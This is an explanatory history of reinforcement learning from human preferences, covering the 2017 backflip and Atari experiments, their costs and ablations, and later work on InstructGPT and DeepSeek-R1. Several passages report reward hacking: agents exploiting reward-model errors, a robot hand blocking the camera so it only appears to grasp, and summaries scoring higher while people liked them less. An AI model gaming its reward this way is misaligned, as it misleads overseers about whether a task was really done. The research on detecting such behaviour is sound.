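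The idea that human signals make poor rewards was partly right. The contractors' signals were worse than the program's, but agents could usually still learn from them. Comparing clips also kept the contractors from praising everything or pointing at the next object, as Sophie's trainers had done.

### Backflips and a hand-written rival

Benchmarks with a hidden score were only a test. Christiano and colleagues wanted the method for tasks without a programmed reward, and they tried three:

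- The Hopper learned to perform one backflip after another and land upright, from 900 comparisons in under an hour.
- The Half-Cheetah, a running robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour.
- A car in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, from about 1,300 comparisons, though changes in the background confused it.

The authors gave the feedback themselves and judged the results from videos because there was no score to measure. The backflips look impressive in the recordings, but the experiments give outsiders no numbers for comparing the method with another.

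They did make one comparison. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the laboratory's announcement, they spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand:

reward = s × (1 + 0.3h + 0.1m + 0.05b).

Here s is the speed of backward rotation, h is the robot's height, b is its backward speed, and m is the sum of each motor's command times the speed of its joint. The Hopper learned to flip with this reward too, but OpenAI describes the result as "a lot less elegant" than the backflip learned from labels, and programming the reward took more than twice as long as labelling.

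This record of working time covers only one task, and the people who did both jobs had invented one of the methods and also judged the outcome. It also leaves out the months spent on the labelling system, so the formula would have been less work for someone who wanted only one backflip.

### Taking the system apart

Christiano and colleagues also ran ablations, which remove or change one part of a system to see how much it contributes. Every ablation used synthetic labels, 700 per robot task and about 5,500 per Atari game.

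Agents did particularly badly when the team collected all the labels at the beginning. The reward model was then trained only on situations that a beginner gets into. As the agent improves, it reaches new situations where the model's predictions can be badly wrong, and it learns to exploit errors that raise its predicted reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally indefinitely. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike explained that neural networks are bad at recognising unfamiliar inputs and still give confident answers. The team had not tried to detect such inputs automatically.

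Asking for labels throughout training corrects many of the model's errors, because the person sees the odd behaviour and rejects it, but it doesn't correct the person's own errors. OpenAI's announcement describes another experiment, in which a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. The hand had exploited human judgement much as the same laboratory's racing boat had exploited a programmed score the year before.

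On the robot tasks, comparing clips of 15 to 60 time steps worked much better than comparing single moments, which would have required many more comparisons to get the same results. A longer clip gives the model more information per answer but less per frame. It also takes longer to watch, although people need some time to understand even a very short clip. Christiano and colleagues therefore used the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to length. With shorter clips, people would have spent most of their time working out what was going on.

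The researchers also tried training the reward model on exact scores for each clip instead of choices between clips. Choices worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because rewards there vary widely in size, which makes their exact values hard to predict. On Atari, where they had reduced every reward to its sign (−1, 0 or 1), neither was consistently better. They used choices mainly because people found it easier to choose consistently between clips than to score them consistently. These experiments didn't test that, because a program supplied the labels instead of people.

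On some tasks, choosing questions by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random. Researchers in preference-based RL had put much of their effort into picking informative questions. By 2017 a rough method was good enough, because another few hundred answers were easy to collect.

### What the labels cost

The contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. Christiano and colleagues calculate that the 5,000 or so labels for a typical Atari run took roughly five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. A suitable virtual machine cost about $700 a month and training took a day, so computing added about $25. The total was around $61, excluding failed attempts and the salaries of the people who built the system.

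Halving the number of labels would have saved only $18. The researchers concluded that reducing human feedback further was already bringing diminishing returns. The 2012 methods had the opposite priority, using a great deal of computation to avoid collecting a few dozen answers.

The reward model made the price so low. Each Atari agent trained for 50 million time steps. At 15 steps a second, the speed of the clips, that is about 926 hours of play, or 23 working weeks. Paying someone the minimum wage to watch it once would cost about $6,700, nearly 190 times as much as the labels. The contractors instead compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, which add up to 275,000 steps, or 0.55 per cent of the total. This fits the less than 1 per cent given in the first version of the paper, but is higher than the "about 0.1%" in the conference abstract, which doesn't state how Christiano and colleagues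 counted.

In 2017, unlike in 2012, researchers had an agent that could make use of five hours of labels. The labels had not become cheaper. The US federal minimum wage was already $7.25 an hour in 2012, so five hours of labelling would have cost the same then.

Christiano and colleagues followed the basic approach of the 2012 preference method but collected about a hundred times as many comparisons. They estimate that this took less than ten times as much human time, because people judged short clips instead of whole runs. If a clip takes four seconds to judge and a whole run takes 40, the 15 comparisons that the 2012 method needed per task would take ten minutes. The 700 comparisons for a robot task would take 47 minutes, less than five times as long, but the 5,500 for an Atari game would take about six hours, or 37 times as long. The estimate therefore works for the robots but looks too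 optimistic for Atari. It is also hypothetical, because in 2012 a program answered the questions instead of a person. In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues claim only that whole runs would need about ten times as much human time per comparison.

### Many changes at the same time

It is tempting to credit the success to the deep reward model, but much else had changed since 2012.

| Part of the system | Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Tested separately in 2017? |
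|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge compares | Whole runs | Clips of 1–2 seconds | Clips against single moments, but not against whole runs |
| Reward model | Weighted sum of clustered features | Ensemble of neural networks | One network against three, but no weighted sum |
| Policy training | Search over 37 or 397 weights | Deep RL (A2C and TRPO) | No |
| Tasks | Simulated car and cancer treatment | Simulated robots and Atari games | A simple pendulum included for comparison |
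| Judge | Program | Contractors, authors and a program | Yes, people against a program |
| Comparisons per task | About 15 | 700 to 5,500 | Partly, with different numbers of synthetic labels |

Wilson and colleagues had already used short clips in 2012, but the clips being compared had to start from the same state. Christiano and colleagues dropped this requirement and found that people could still make useful comparisons.

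The standard simulators, the Arcade Learning Environment and MuJoCo, also helped because they run much faster than real time. An agent could collect 70 hours of backflipping experience while a person spent less than an hour labelling, far faster than a real robot could have.

### Where a deep reward model was needed

No experiment in the paper replaced the reward network with a weighted sum. It is doubtful that the robot tasks needed a network, because their true rewards are simple functions of distances, positions and speeds. Most are weighted sums of these quantities, and the rest also use products of two of them. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a simpler reward model would have been possible for these tasks. They used a network, with two layers of 64 units, so that the same system would also work on tasks with more complicated rewards.

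For the Hopper, the alternative could have been simple. Eleven numbers describe its state and three control its motors, which makes 14 inputs. Adding every product of two inputs, including squares, gives 119 terms. A reward model with one learned weight per term could represent any reward of the benchmark's type, and 700 comparisons might well have been enough to fit it. The artificial tests in 2012 had already used up to 100 features.

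Even for the backflip, a weighted sum could at least have expressed a reward that produces the behaviour. The hand-written formula, when multiplied out, is a weighted sum of products of at most three inputs, and there are 679 possible terms of this kind, compared with 900 labels. Such a sum might not have captured whatever made the backflip trained from labels more elegant.

In Atari, a deep reward model was probably necessary because the input was raw pixels. A weighted sum of pixels might be enough in Pong, where the ball appears behind a paddle only when somebody is about to score. But in Seaquest, a torpedo can hit a fish almost anywhere on the screen, and a weighted sum of pixels can't express that two objects are in the same place. The linear version of TAMER learned nothing useful from the pixels of Bowling, which also suggests that a deep model was needed, although it differed from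 Deep TAMER in other ways. A designer could instead have supplied features such as the positions of the torpedo and the fish, but would have had to program new ones for each game.

The older methods searched directly for policies with at most a few hundred weights. Christiano and colleagues describe the tasks in that work as having four degrees of freedom, compared with dozens in theirs. Without deep RL, the agent could not have learned these harder tasks well even from a perfect reward, so better policy training may have been the decisive change for the robots. A direct test would keep the clips, the contractors and TRPO, and replace only the reward network with a weighted sum. If the robots still learned to walk, the 2012 methods were limited by the agent rather than by its model of human preferences.

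### A safety project inside RL laboratories

The experiment was the work of six researchers from two laboratories: Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown from OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg from DeepMind. Their longer-term concern in training an agent to play Pong without seeing the score was that powerful AI systems would pursue goals that people had specified badly. OpenAI presents the method as a step towards safe AI because people would no longer have to write goal functions, where even a small error can lead to dangerous behaviour. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues give the same reason and add that a person who keeps giving feedback can notice and correct unwanted behaviour.

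Interviews from the time support this account. Amodei told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that a simple game-playing agent, a cleaning robot and an artificial general intelligence can all go wrong in the same way, by having the wrong objective. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that the project's long-term question was what objective to give a general AI once someone builds one. He called the work a small step in a direction that "wasn't explored very much before".

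The safety motive also influenced the choice of tasks. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a visitor's published notes, records Amodei's view that the most valuable safety research also helps with present problems, and that researchers can pursue it like any other machine learning. In an interview with TIME, Christiano recalled that the team picked simulated robots and games because deep RL already worked best there. On those tasks, the team could attribute a failure to the human feedback rather than the RL algorithm, and other researchers could compare the results with familiar scores.

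Few people were involved. When Wiblin interviewed Amodei, OpenAI had about 55 staff, and its safety team was Amodei and Christiano, with a third member about to join. Amodei thought OpenAI and DeepMind were unusual in focusing on RL across many environments, and both had safety teams. People who wanted agents to learn from human judgement could therefore work beside people who knew how to train deep RL agents. Akrour and colleagues had wanted a similar kind of learning in 2012, but the RL methods that Christiano and colleagues relied on did not yet exist.

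The dates of those methods limit how much the safety motive can explain. DQN appeared in 2013, TRPO in 2015, and the algorithm on which A2C is based in 2016, so the experiment as it was run could hardly have happened before 2016. An Atari version using DQN might have been possible a few years earlier, though DQN's stored value estimates would have had to adjust to a changing reward. A lack of demand can therefore explain at most a few years of the three-decade delay since Tesauro's first networks.

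Christiano thinks somebody else would have run a similar experiment soon afterwards. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called RLHF very simple compared with many ideas and said his contribution was "mostly a case of acceleration". Deep TAMER gives this view some support, because another group combined deep networks with human feedback in the same year. But that group knew of the 2017 experiment, so the two projects were not fully independent.

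Christiano expressed this view in the discussion of his essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, while answering critics who thought the method had sped up AI development dangerously. Their charge is weaker if others would have developed it anyway. One critic replied that, before ChatGPT, no other laboratory focused on AI capabilities had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded. This suggests that even a published and inexpensive method did not spread quickly by itself.

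On balance, the available techniques determined how early the experiment could have been done, and the safety motive probably brought it forward by a few years at most. Demand from people with practical tasks that required human judgement played little part in 2017. Christiano told TIME that the team next looked for more realistic tasks and turned to language models.

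## Language models, 2019–2026: tasks without a programmed reward

The 2017 experiment showed that a deep reward model could train an agent on a few thousand comparisons. If learning from human feedback had lacked only such a model, it should soon have spread wherever researchers used RL. If the main obstacle was instead that hardly any task needed a human judge, it should have spread only where no program could score the result, and researchers working on games with a score would have carried on as before.

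### Games and robots after 2017

The first follow-up to the 2017 experiment also used Atari games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. Three of the six authors had worked on the 2017 experiment. The agents first imitated a few games played by an expert, then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons, or about nine hours of labelling.

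Agents trained only on comparisons achieved nothing in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where points are so rare that the judge had no reason to prefer either clip in most pairs. Demonstrations solved that problem, and agents trained on both demonstrations and comparisons outperformed those trained by imitation alone in at least seven of the nine games.

Learning from the score still usually worked better. Agents with the same demonstrations and access to the score did better in seven games, and in Seaquest they earned 12,400 points, compared with 500 for agents that learned from labels. A program produced the labels in this comparison, so human error can't explain the gap. Ibarz and colleagues consider the comparison unfair because the labels covered less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience. But a researcher who has the score can use it at every step without collecting labels.

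Agents trained on contractors' labels did clearly worse than agents trained on the program's labels in three games and better in only one. In Pong and Breakout, contractors favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball, so the agent could sometimes gain by missing it and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which don't affect the score, and the agent became passive.

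The team also froze the reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In three games the agents found loopholes, and their predicted reward rose while their true score collapsed. Continuing to collect labels during training helped, as it had in 2017.

Tasks in which robots handle real objects rarely come with a score, so human judgement was more useful there. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, used people's judgements to learn a reward for each new task. They used this reward to score all their existing camera recordings, including those from other tasks, and trained the policy on them without running the robot. In some cases the robot then did better than people operating it by remote control.

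Other researchers kept trying to reduce the number of human labels needed. In *PEBBLE* (2021), the agent first explores without feedback so that its early clips show varied behaviour. Whenever the reward model changes, the program recalculates the rewards for all the agent's past experience. *B-Pref* (2021) noted that preference-based RL still had no commonly adopted benchmark, and proposed one. Because testing every algorithm on real people would take too long, the benchmark uses simulated teachers that make various human-like mistakes. These teachers need a true reward to judge by, so the benchmark consists of tasks that a program can score.

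These examples don't show the total amount of work, but a field without a shared benchmark four years after its best-known result was probably still small. The 2017 result alone did not end the field's marginal status.

### Programmed rewards for text

A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers pretrain it on huge amounts of writing without human labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) lists many earlier attempts to apply RL to text with programmed rewards. These rewards were usually BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries, which both count the words and short word sequences that a text shares with a reference written by a person.

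If the reference summary is "the dog bit the man", the summary "the man bit the dog" gets a high score although it is false, because it contains all five words and three of the four pairs of adjacent words. "A pet attacked somebody" is true but scores zero because it shares no words with the reference. Counting shared words doesn't measure whether a summary is accurate or leaves out the main point.

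Many requests to a chatbot have no suitable reference answer. One of OpenAI's sample requests is for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and makes friends with a seal. Two excellent stories may have few words in common, so word overlap with a reference would be a poor measure of quality. Code can check that the story mentions a bear and stays under a word limit, but a dull story can pass every check a programmer thought to include.

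OpenAI replaced these scores with human judgements in three projects. Ziegler and colleagues worked on style and summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) focused on summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to almost any written request and introduced the InstructGPT models.

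| Project | Human judgements | Labellers | Weights in the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 5,000 choices per style and 60,000 per summary data set, each the best of four texts | Workers hired through Scale AI | 774 million |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 64,832 comparisons of two summaries | Workers hired through Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | 1.3 and 6.7 billion |
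| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Rankings of four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts | About 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion |

### From cheerful sentences to general instructions

In the style task, the model continued a passage from a book, and labellers picked the most cheerful or most vividly descriptive of four continuations. With four options, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

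P(b is chosen) = exp r(b) / Σ exp r(i),

where the sum runs over all four. If the reward model gives them scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the first has a 53 per cent chance of being chosen.

A model that only maximised this reward could end up writing strings of happy words that nobody would call a story. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

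Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained continues passage x with text y, and ρ(y|x) is the probability under the original model. With β at 0.1, the penalty for a text that has become 20 times as likely is 0.1 × ln 20, or 0.30. The penalty keeps the writing coherent and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

Labellers preferred the cheerful model's continuations to the original model's 88 per cent of the time, and the descriptive model's 86 per cent of the time. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model on an automatic reward, a classifier of positive text trained on Amazon reviews. Labellers preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77 per cent of the time. The classifier was available and free, but it had learned to recognise positive product reviews rather than cheerful stories.

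The model was less successful at summarizing. It learned to copy whole sentences, which made up 71 per cent of its summaries of Reddit posts and 98 per cent of its news summaries. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people 96 per cent of the time for Reddit and 84 per cent for news, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even better. Copying usually kept a summary accurate, and labellers could check for it quickly. On Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with the labellers' choice among four summaries only 46 per cent of the time, and with each other about 60 per cent of the time.

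Stiennon and colleagues changed how they worked with labellers by training them, answering their questions in a chat room, monitoring their agreement with the researchers and collecting labels in large batches. Labellers and researchers then agreed on 77 per cent of paired comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. This rate can't be compared directly with the earlier 46 per cent, because choosing between two summaries is easier than choosing among four.

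Labellers preferred summaries from the feedback-trained 1.3-billion-weight model to the Reddit users' own 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitating people's summaries. The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, which explains part of the advantage, but the 6.7-billion-weight model still won about 65 per cent of comparisons after a correction for length. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show that comparisons are a better use of labellers' time than demonstrations.

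For InstructGPT, contractors wrote model answers to about 13,000 prompts, which the language model learned to imitate. They then ranked several answers to each prompt to train the reward model. Four answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36, so the 33,000 rankings contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Like those from Tesauro's backgammon choices, these comparisons are not independent, and the reward model overfitted when the researchers treated them as if they were.

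Labellers preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model with more than 100 times as many weights. Part of this gain came from the demonstrations, but the rankings and RL also made a substantial difference. About 73 per cent of the time, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations.

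### What pretraining changed

The Atari agents of 2017 began by acting at random, but a pretrained language model can already write readable sentences and some good summaries. Labellers can therefore judge meaningful differences from the start, and RL has good behaviour to reinforce. When the model learned to write in a given style, labels on the original model's text worked as well as labels collected during training. For summaries, collecting labels during training still helped.

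Pretraining also reduced what the reward model had to learn from human feedback. The Atari reward model had to learn to process images from a few thousand comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues started with the pretrained language model and replaced its output with a weighted sum of the 1,280 numbers it uses to represent a text. Training on human choices then adjusted the weights. The weighted sum was no more complicated than those in TAMER, but its features came from a network that had learned them from a vast amount of writing.

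Pretraining helps some tasks more than others. Ibarz and colleagues had tried using parts of a network pretrained on photographs in their Atari reward model, and found slight gains in only a few games. Atari screens look little like photographs, whereas language models train on text that includes all kinds of stories and summaries.

Third, one label could cover the whole task. In Atari, people judged only short clips of a long game. A summary in the 2020 project had fewer than 48 tokens, so labellers read all of it. The reward model gave it a single score at the end, which did not have to be divided among the words. Labellers also compared answers to the same prompt, which avoided the problem of comparing clips that start from different situations.

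Stiennon and colleagues tested whether reward models improved more with size or with more labels. They trained models with 160 million to 13 billion weights on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of labels raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. In this range, model size limited accuracy at least as much as the number of labels did. The best reward model approached the accuracy of a single human judge.

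The 6.7-billion-weight reward model also detected errors that word counting would miss. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97 per cent of the time.

### Why the labels were worth buying

Judging text takes much longer than judging a game clip. Stiennon and colleagues report that labellers spent thousands of hours producing their training data. If the total was only 2,000 hours, each comparison took nearly two minutes on average, compared with three to five seconds for a clip in 2017. Those 2,000 hours would be more than 300 times the labelling time for one Atari game, and would cost at least $14,500 at the US minimum wage, not counting the researchers' time.

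OpenAI paid for human labels because the alternatives were worse. The automatic metric ROUGE matched labellers' preferences in 57 per cent of comparisons between summaries from models without feedback training, but in only about 50 per cent, no better than chance, once the models had improved. Training a larger language model was far more expensive than collecting labels. Training the largest InstructGPT model on demonstrations and with RL took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, and it helped OpenAI's customers more than a hundredfold increase in model size.

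In Ouyang and colleagues' data, classification and question answering, which programs can often score, made up about 18 per cent of those customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. Public data sets had the opposite emphasis because researchers had designed them for automatic scoring. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to models trained on two large collections of such data in 78 and 79 per cent of cases. InstructGPT had an advantage, because the test requests came from the same source as its training data. Even so, the result suggests that researchers' preference for tasks that programs could score had drawn work on text away from much of what people wanted.

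Cost still mattered, so OpenAI paid only one contractor to label most comparisons, although using several would have shown where people disagreed. Labellers' habits also affected the result. InstructGPT sometimes did not give a plain answer to a simple question, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was because they had told labellers to reward humility.

Researchers, not customers, started this line of work. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote the 2019 and 2020 papers, and Christiano and Leike co-wrote the 2022 one. Ziegler and colleagues gave safety as a reason for moving to language, because people express complex values in words. Only the InstructGPT project, which trained on customers' requests, shows clear evidence of practical demand.

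### Rewards from checked answers

Some requests do have answers that a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks to train a language model to reason. The first version, R1-Zero, learned from two programmed rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers. To check correctness, a program compared final answers to mathematics problems with the known solutions and ran code for programming problems on a set of tests.

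For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and the algorithm compared each answer's reward r with those of the whole group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and four of the 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and no person has to judge the steps leading to each answer.

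R1-Zero's accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the average of human competitors. The model wrote about 5.3 million answers during training. Marking them at one a minute would take a person more than 40 years of full-time work. Like TD-Gammon, R1-Zero could train on this scale because a program determined whether it had succeeded. R1-Zero also depended on pretraining, after which it could already produce some correct solutions.

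DeepSeek did not use a neural reward model for these subjects, and Guo and colleagues give two reasons. They had observed that models learn to exploit neural reward models during large-scale RL, and retraining the reward model to correct this takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. Earlier results support the first reason. Ibarz and colleagues had seen agents exploit frozen reward models in Atari, and Stiennon and colleagues found that after too much training against a reward model, summaries scored higher but labellers liked them less.

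R1-Zero was poor at general writing and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make DeepSeek-R1, the finished model, the team therefore combined several sources of feedback and data:

| Kind of task | Source of feedback or data |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and logic with definite answers | A program checks the final answer |
| Programming problems | A program runs tests |
| Keeping to one language | A program calculates the share of words in the right language |
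| Helpfulness in general requests | A reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, judged by the language model DeepSeek-V3 |
| Safety | A reward model trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, labelled safe or unsafe |
| Tasks without a reliable reward, such as some kinds of writing | Examples annotated by people, and only a few hundred steps of RL |

Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, provided the labels for helpfulness. It judged each pair of answers four times, with their order randomized because position can affect the verdict. The team averaged the verdicts and kept only pairs with a clear difference. Unlike the synthetic feedback used for Atari, these labels were not derived from a true reward. They may reflect human preferences that DeepSeek-V3 absorbed in training, along with its own errors.

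The team used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final RL stage, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. During that stage, the model's score rose from 62 to 88 on AlpacaEval and from 76 to 92 on ArenaHard, two tests of general helpfulness, while most of its mathematics scores changed little. Language models also judge the answers in both tests, and DeepSeek-V3 had chosen between answers using ArenaHard's prompt format. These scores are therefore weaker evidence of what people preferred than the labellers' verdicts on InstructGPT.

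People still annotated examples for tasks that neither a program nor a reward model could judge reliably. Models had taken over much of the comparison labelling that contractors did for InstructGPT, and automatic checks covered subjects with definite answers. It is unclear from one company's methods how common this division of labour is. RLHF has not disappeared, and Lambert's 2026 book is devoted to it.

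### Where reward models spread

The first prediction, that deep reward models would spread wherever researchers used RL, fits the evidence poorly. They remained a specialist subject in games, where a score was available. DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest case, because one company used deep reward models to train the same model for some tasks but not others. The company used programmed rewards wherever a program could check the answer, even though it knew how to build deep reward models and had the computing power to run them, so differences in money or expertise between laboratories can't explain the choice.

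The second prediction, that human labels would spread to tasks no program can score, was more accurate than the first. Human labels became important for summaries and general requests, and DeepSeek used reward models for helpfulness and safety. However, there had been no good programmed reward for conversation when Cobot entered LambdaMOO in 2000, or for summaries in 2015. These tasks had long needed human judgment, but only pretrained models could write a range of answers worth judging and provide the basis for a reward model that could tell those answers apart.

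Robotics is harder to reconcile with the second prediction. Many household tasks have no programmed reward, and Cabi and colleagues showed that people's judgements could be used to train a real robot. If the lack of a programmed reward were enough, the method should have spread as quickly in robotics as it did in text. But robots have to collect their experience in the physical world, and in 2019 they had nothing comparable to a language model's pretraining.
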